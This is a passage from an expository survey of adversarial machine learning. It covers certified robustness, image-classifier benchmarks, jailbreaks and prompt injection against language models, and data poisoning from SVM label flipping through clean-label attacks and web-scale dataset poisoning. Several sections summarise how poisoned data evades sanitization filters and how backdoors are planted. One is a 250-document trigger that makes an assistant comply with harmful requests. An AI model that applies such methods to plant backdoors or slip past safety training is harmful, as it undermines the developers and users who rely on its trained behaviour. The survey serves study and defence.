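An attacker's change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof considers the worst case, in which the winning label's region ends in a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, so the label loses votes as fast as possible. Even then, the cloud has to move by σ Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the label's original share of the votes, before half the copies are across the boundary. With σ = 0.25, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe against changes up to a length of 0.32, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 0.58.

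The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The sample size also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. A hundred times as many copies would raise it only to 0.95. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 predictions per image as a typical figure, so smoothing moves much of the computation from training to everyday use. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise.

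Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. For a photograph of AlexNet's input size, that is a distortion of about 0.0013, a fifth of the average distortion that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches.

### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a stronger attack. Its main table covers CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, to each pixel value. In April 2026 it included these results:

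| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Small certified network (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), ranked first | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presented the leading network, which still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). The attacks make it misclassify about a fifth of the images that it otherwise gets right, and a better attack might raise that share. For the small certified network, a proof covers 32.24% of the images, so its true robustness is known to within half a percentage point.

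Some sources, including *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), instead rank a model called MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes the network that RobustBench ranks first and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. An attack adapted to this operation lowered MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

Most of the progress since 2017 has come from larger models and more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images in training, and *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large ones from industrial laboratories. Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, the top-ranked model in RobustBench classifies 75.22% of clean images correctly and 42.66%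 of attacked ones.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, though how much depends on the comparison. The leading network is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one in the table, and 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found, which scores 99.5%. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

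### Language and multimodal models

Attackers have since turned to language models, which produce text instead of one label from a fixed list. Developers train these models to refuse some requests. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words such a request so that the model complies anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model processes for someone else.

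Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because words can't change gradually, a difficulty Lowd and Meek had already met with spam. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients only to suggest replacements, which they then tested. The text they found on open models also worked on some commercial models that they couldn't inspect, another instance of transfer. Models that accept images are again vulnerable to gradient attacks, since pixels can change gradually. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that altered images could make such models produce text they would normally refuse to write, while the text attacks of the time were much less reliable.

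Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that this shift has made the field's problems harder and less clearly defined. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed by more than ε, and a short program can check both conditions. With a jailbreak, there is no natural limit on the input, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Commercial models also change without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little progress.

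Results from later that year support the part about evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. As in the 2018 audit, defenders had tested against fixed attacks not designed for their systems.

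### Whether tiny changes are the right test

Critics have long objected that few real attackers need to keep their changes invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The attacker in such cases usually chooses the whole input, and nobody compares it with an unaltered original.

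Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a similar point from industry experience in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They looked at phishing pages that had got past a commercial machine-learning detector and found simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. People who disguise malicious PDF files have no reason to keep their changes small either.

Defenders of the small-change test mostly accept the description. In slides on their audit, Athalye and colleagues call the definition of an adversarial example as a small change "not complete" but "easy to formalize". They call the broader definition, any input crafted to fool a network, correct but hard to formalise. They reply that a fixed limit lets researchers search for the worst case, which random tests would miss, and compare defences over many years. It also sets a minimum standard, since an attacker allowed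 to do more than change each pixel slightly can do at least as much damage.

That reply justifies taking failures on the test seriously, but it gives much less reason to trust successes. A detector that withstood every change of up to 8/255 per pixel might still miss a phishing page with a cropped logo, because cropping changes many pixels by far more than that.

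## Poisoning research after 2012

The 2012 SVM attack assumed that the attacker controlled labels and had the victim's training data, and that the learner's training problem could be solved exactly. Later researchers dropped these assumptions one at a time.

### Changing only the labels

Some attackers, such as users who give a spam filter false feedback, can only change labels. In the earlier four-point example, the negatives are at −2 and −1 and the positives at 1 and 2. Relabelling the point at 2 makes the SVM classify everything as negative. Relabelling the point at 1 does less harm, because it only moves the boundary to somewhere between 1 and 2.

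Finding the most harmful set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022; journal version 2015) compared four approximate methods in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. One method treats the labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient through retraining much as the 2012 attack did, and flips the labels that have moved furthest. Another builds groups of flips that do more damage together than separately.

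In one test on 200 artificial points, flipping 20 labels raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. On real data, flipping 20% of the labels could raise the error to almost 50%, while flipping the same number at random raised it to barely 30%.

Some researchers had recommended RBF kernels as a protection because they limit the effect of distant planted points, but that doesn't help when the attacker flips labels instead of moving points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary may even be easier to bend with a few well-chosen label flips. Their attack still assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set.

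### Attacking without the victim's data

Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2012 that an attacker could work with data from a similar source, but they did not try it. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* by attacking ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net. All three methods fit a weighted sum of the features by least squares and penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights. LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects a subset of the features. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

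The derivation follows the one for SVMs. At the solution, the slopes of the training objective are zero, and they must stay zero when the planted point moves. This gives linear equations for the change in the weights. LASSO's penalty has a kink at zero, where its slope could be anything from −1 to 1, but the total slope must be zero, which determines the value to use.

The researchers trained each method on the keyword counts of 300 PDF files and tested it on 5,000 others. When planted files made up 20% of the training data, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and the other two methods did slightly better. Attacks computed on a separate set of 300 files worked about as well as attacks computed on the victim's own, so the attacker didn't need the victim's training data. However, the separate set came from the same collection, so it resembled the victim's data about as closely as a substitute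 could.

Poisoning also changed which keywords LASSO selected. Two random selections of 30 keywords from the 114 available would share about eight. With less than 5% of the training files planted, LASSO's selection overlapped with its original one hardly more than a random selection would. Xiao and colleagues concluded that an attacker can control the selection almost at will. But they did not try to make LASSO pick particular keywords, so their measurements support only the weaker claim that the selection became nearly unrelated to the original.

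### Running training backwards

Solving equations for the change in the weights is impractical for neural networks. For a model with p parameters, the equations use a p × p matrix of second derivatives. With 450,000 parameters, that matrix has about 200 billion entries. The equations also hold only at an exact minimum of the training objective, and people usually stop training a network before it reaches one.

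Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues avoided both problems in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They treated training as a fixed number of gradient steps and applied the chain rule to each step, starting with the last.

A model with one weight w shows how this works. Suppose training minimises ½w² + ½(w − x)², where x is the planted point. With x = 4, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.25, the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, on its way to 2. The attacker wants to know how much the final weight changes if x changes a little. Each step adds 0.25 times the change in x directly, and halves whatever change the earlier steps had produced. Going backwards over three steps, the contributions are

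0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375.

With unlimited training, the weight would end at x/2, so the exact answer would be 0.5. Three steps already give seven eighths of it.

A network's slopes differ from step to step, so the attacker needs the weights at every stage of training. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by undoing the steps, adding back what each one subtracted. As published, it uses the later weights to compute the amount to add back, so the recovered weights are only approximate. In the example, it goes back from 1.75 to 1.625 instead of 1.5. The error does no harm there because the contributions are the same everywhere, but for a network it is a reason to keep the steps small.

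On a spam data set with 100 training emails, attackers who controlled 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small network with ten hidden units to 25%. Emails planted to attack one linear classifier harmed the other about as much and the network somewhat less. Emails planted to attack the network worked poorly against the linear classifiers.

The method of Muñoz-González and colleagues could compute a gradient for a deep network, but it did little damage in their test on a larger one. They planted 10 images among 1,000 MNIST digits and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Its error hardly rose, while the same number of planted images raised the error of a linear classifier from 2% to 4.3%.

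Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, kept the older approach and made it cheaper. An influence function, a tool from statistics, gives the rate at which a trained model changes when one training example counts slightly more. For a small change to the example's features, the effect on the loss of a test example is

−(1/n) ∇L_test · H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_w L,

where n is the number of training examples, H is the matrix of second derivatives and the last term describes how the training example's pull on the weights changes as its features change. Koh and Liang call the resulting attack mathematically equivalent to the 2012 one. They never build H. They only multiply it by vectors, which takes about as much work as computing a gradient, and approximate the effect of H⁻¹ by repeating this many times.

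The influence function assumes that training has converged. In the one-weight example, it immediately gives 0.5, whatever path the weight took, but the correct answer is 0.4375 if training stopped after three steps. Running training backwards gives the correct value, but takes longer the more steps there are. The influence function's error from stopping early may be tolerable in practice. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network that had still not converged after 500,000 steps. They then removed training images one at a time and continued training, and the actual effects had a correlation of 0.86 with the predicted ones.

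### Filters, and attacks that get past them

A defender can try to remove planted points before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how much damage the worst possible attack could still do after this filtering. The filters they studied discard points too far from the average of their class.

Suppose some classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.05 on the clean data, and no point that passes the filter can have a loss above 2 under this classifier. If the attacker adds points equal to 3% of the clean data, the total loss per clean point is at most

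0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11.

Training minimizes total loss, so the trained classifier's loss can't exceed 0.11 either. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 11% of the clean data wrong, whatever the attacker planted. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the classifier that gives the lowest such limit, and the search also produces an attack that often comes close to this limit.

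The limit also applies to new inputs only if the data set is large enough for training and test losses to be similar and the filter removes little useful data. The 2012 experiments used 100 training images, which was probably too few to meet the first condition.

For the 1s and 7s of MNIST, one of the pairs attacked in 2012, the upper limit on the error was 7% even when the attacker added 30% planted data. However, this filter used the true class averages. A real filter has to estimate them from data that may already contain planted points, which an attacker can use to shift the averages. Against such a filter, an attack with the same 30% raised the error to 40%. If the attacker added 5% or less, the researchers could still guarantee that the error would stay low.

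Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB film reviews, adding 3% planted data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true averages. The two classes lie close together, and text has many irrelevant features where an attacker can hide changes.

A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tested attacks designed to pass a wider range of filters, including those based on a point's nearest neighbours or on how badly the model fits it. Planting 3% of malicious data raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron email collection and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Many older attacks failed against the same filters, so filtering is still worth doing against an attacker who hasn't planned for it.

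Influence functions can also help a defender. Koh and Liang randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a spam data set and used influence scores to decide which emails a person should recheck. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails the model fitted worst. Random mistakes are easier to find than labels chosen by an attacker, so the test is weak evidence that the method works against deliberate poisoning.

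### Planting one chosen error

A classifier whose error rises to 24% is likely to fail its owner's tests. An attacker who wants the owner to use the model must preserve its overall accuracy and cause only specific errors. Muñoz-González and colleagues had taken a step in this direction by making a digit classifier confuse 8s with 3s. Its error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, but testing each digit separately would still reveal the increase.

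Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made the error depend on a trigger, a pattern that ordinary inputs don't contain. A model that behaves normally except when the trigger is present has a backdoor. Their classifier of US road signs labelled stop signs as speed limits when a yellow sticky note was attached, but otherwise recognised them correctly. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%, so a standard test would not have raised suspicion.

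The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was on average 25% lower on images with the trigger.

Their attacker has more power than the one in 2012. The victim outsources training or downloads a finished model, so the attacker can choose the data, the settings and even the weights. The attacker also has to place the trigger in front of the camera later, so a backdoor combines poisoning and evasion.

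Koh and Liang's attack needs no trigger. They retrained only the last layer of a large image network to tell dogs from fish. They then tried to make the network misclassify one chosen test image by slightly altering one of the 1,800 training images. This worked for 57% of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, and altering ten training images worked for all but one of these test images. The alterations were so small that saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them, so a real attacker would have needed larger ones.

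### Poisoned images with correct labels

Biggio and colleagues had left open how an attacker could do damage without controlling the labels. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues found a way to do this against image classifiers. They used a clean-label attack, in which every planted image has the label an honest person would give it.

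The attack exploits the difference between how an image looks and how a network represents it. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular fish as a dog. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog so that its features in the network's last hidden layer closely match those of the fish, then plants it in the training data. A person correctly labels the picture "dog". During training, the output layer learns to assign that region of the feature space, which also contains the unaltered fish, to dogs.

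Shafahi and colleagues used the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang. For each of 1,099 target images, they planted one image, and they succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The perfect score depends on the last layer having more weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801), which meant it could always fit the planted image. The comparison with Koh and Liang's 57% is also a little unfair, because they limited changes to the image more strictly.

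Retraining the whole network made the attack much harder, because the earlier layers also changed and moved the planted image's features back among those of its own class. A single image no longer worked. In one test with birds and dogs, Shafahi and colleagues had to plant 50 images, each with a faint copy of the target blended into it, to succeed about 60% of the time. The attacker also knew the pretrained weights from which the network started.

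Later work removed these two advantages. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu and colleagues, 2019) described clean-label images that worked on networks the attacker could not inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on networks that the victim trained from random starting weights. It used the two-level optimisation of 2012, but approximated it to make it workable for deep networks. Deep networks therefore seemed resilient in the 2017 experiment partly because the attack was weak.

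A filter that measures how much each training example reduces accuracy won't catch these attacks, because they hardly reduce it. Certified defences instead try to guarantee that a limited number of planted examples can't change a prediction. According to *UTrace* (2024), most of them train many models. In a simple version, the defender divides the training data into 100 separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. One planted example can affect only one model. If a label wins by 70 votes to 30, then 19 planted examples can't overturn the result, because they can at most reduce it to 51 against 49. The drawback is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

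*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify ordinary training without such changes. It describes its framework as the first general one that is both sound and complete, meaning that it certifies every safe model and no others.

### Poisoning data from the web

By the early 2020s, developers were training models on billions of examples from the internet, too many for anyone to check. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could be certain of getting malicious examples into such a data set. They examined ten popular data sets and described two ways to do it.

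One weakness of data sets is that publishers often don't distribute the data itself, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, so people who download it later may receive something different from what the publisher saw. Another weakness affects data sets that take periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. A malicious edit made at the right moment can enter the snapshot before a moderator removes it.

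Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A downloader can check that each file is unchanged, and Carlini and colleagues supplied this check for the most popular download program. A site can copy its pages in random order, or wait for moderators to review recent edits. As of 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a data set of this size.

They estimated that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection for training language models. The risk depends on whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents.

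### A fixed number of documents

In earlier experiments with language models, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. In 2024, for example, one group found that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it could plant several kinds of backdoor. On this assumption, large models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text.

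In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption that larger models take more poisoned documents to attack. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the training data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model.

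| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens (word pieces) | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents in a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the training text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depended on the share of training documents that were poisoned, the attacker would need about 22 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest. The attacker would need no more for the largest model if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, while the amount of text that outsiders can tamper with keeps growing.

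Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The attacker's goal probably matters too. In the attack on a centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, genuine traffic pulled the centre back, so the attacker's share of the traffic limited how far the centre could move. Ordinary text does little to counteract a backdoor, because it doesn't contain the trigger and so gives the model no examples of what should follow it. The result is also consistent with Kearns and Li's limits on malicious errors, because those limits concern a learner's overall error, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

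In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text did, however, slowly weaken the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples.

Souly and colleagues chose the narrow goal of producing gibberish because they could measure it without further training. In most uses, gibberish would be more a nuisance than a danger. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or misuse its tools, which may take many more examples to learn. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

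The researchers also tried a more harmful goal during fine-tuning. They trained an assistant with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of planted examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and getting it is usually harder than publishing text on the public web.

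Developers discard much of the text they collect from the web, so a planted document may never reach the training set. In the 2025 experiments, nobody had to get the 250 documents past developers' filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers attackers who add text to other people's web pages, and introduces a method for measuring whether such text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. It argues for looking beyond Wikipedia on the grounds that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern collection, while most of the rest comes from general web crawls.

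The share of poisoned data may still be the right measure for attacks on a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies language models trained with a set proportion of gibberish or of answers in the wrong language, and measures the damage on clean text. Its experiments use no trigger, so they neither confirm nor contradict the figure of 250. Without a trigger, clean and planted data have opposing effects on the same behaviour, as they did in the SVM attack of 2012.
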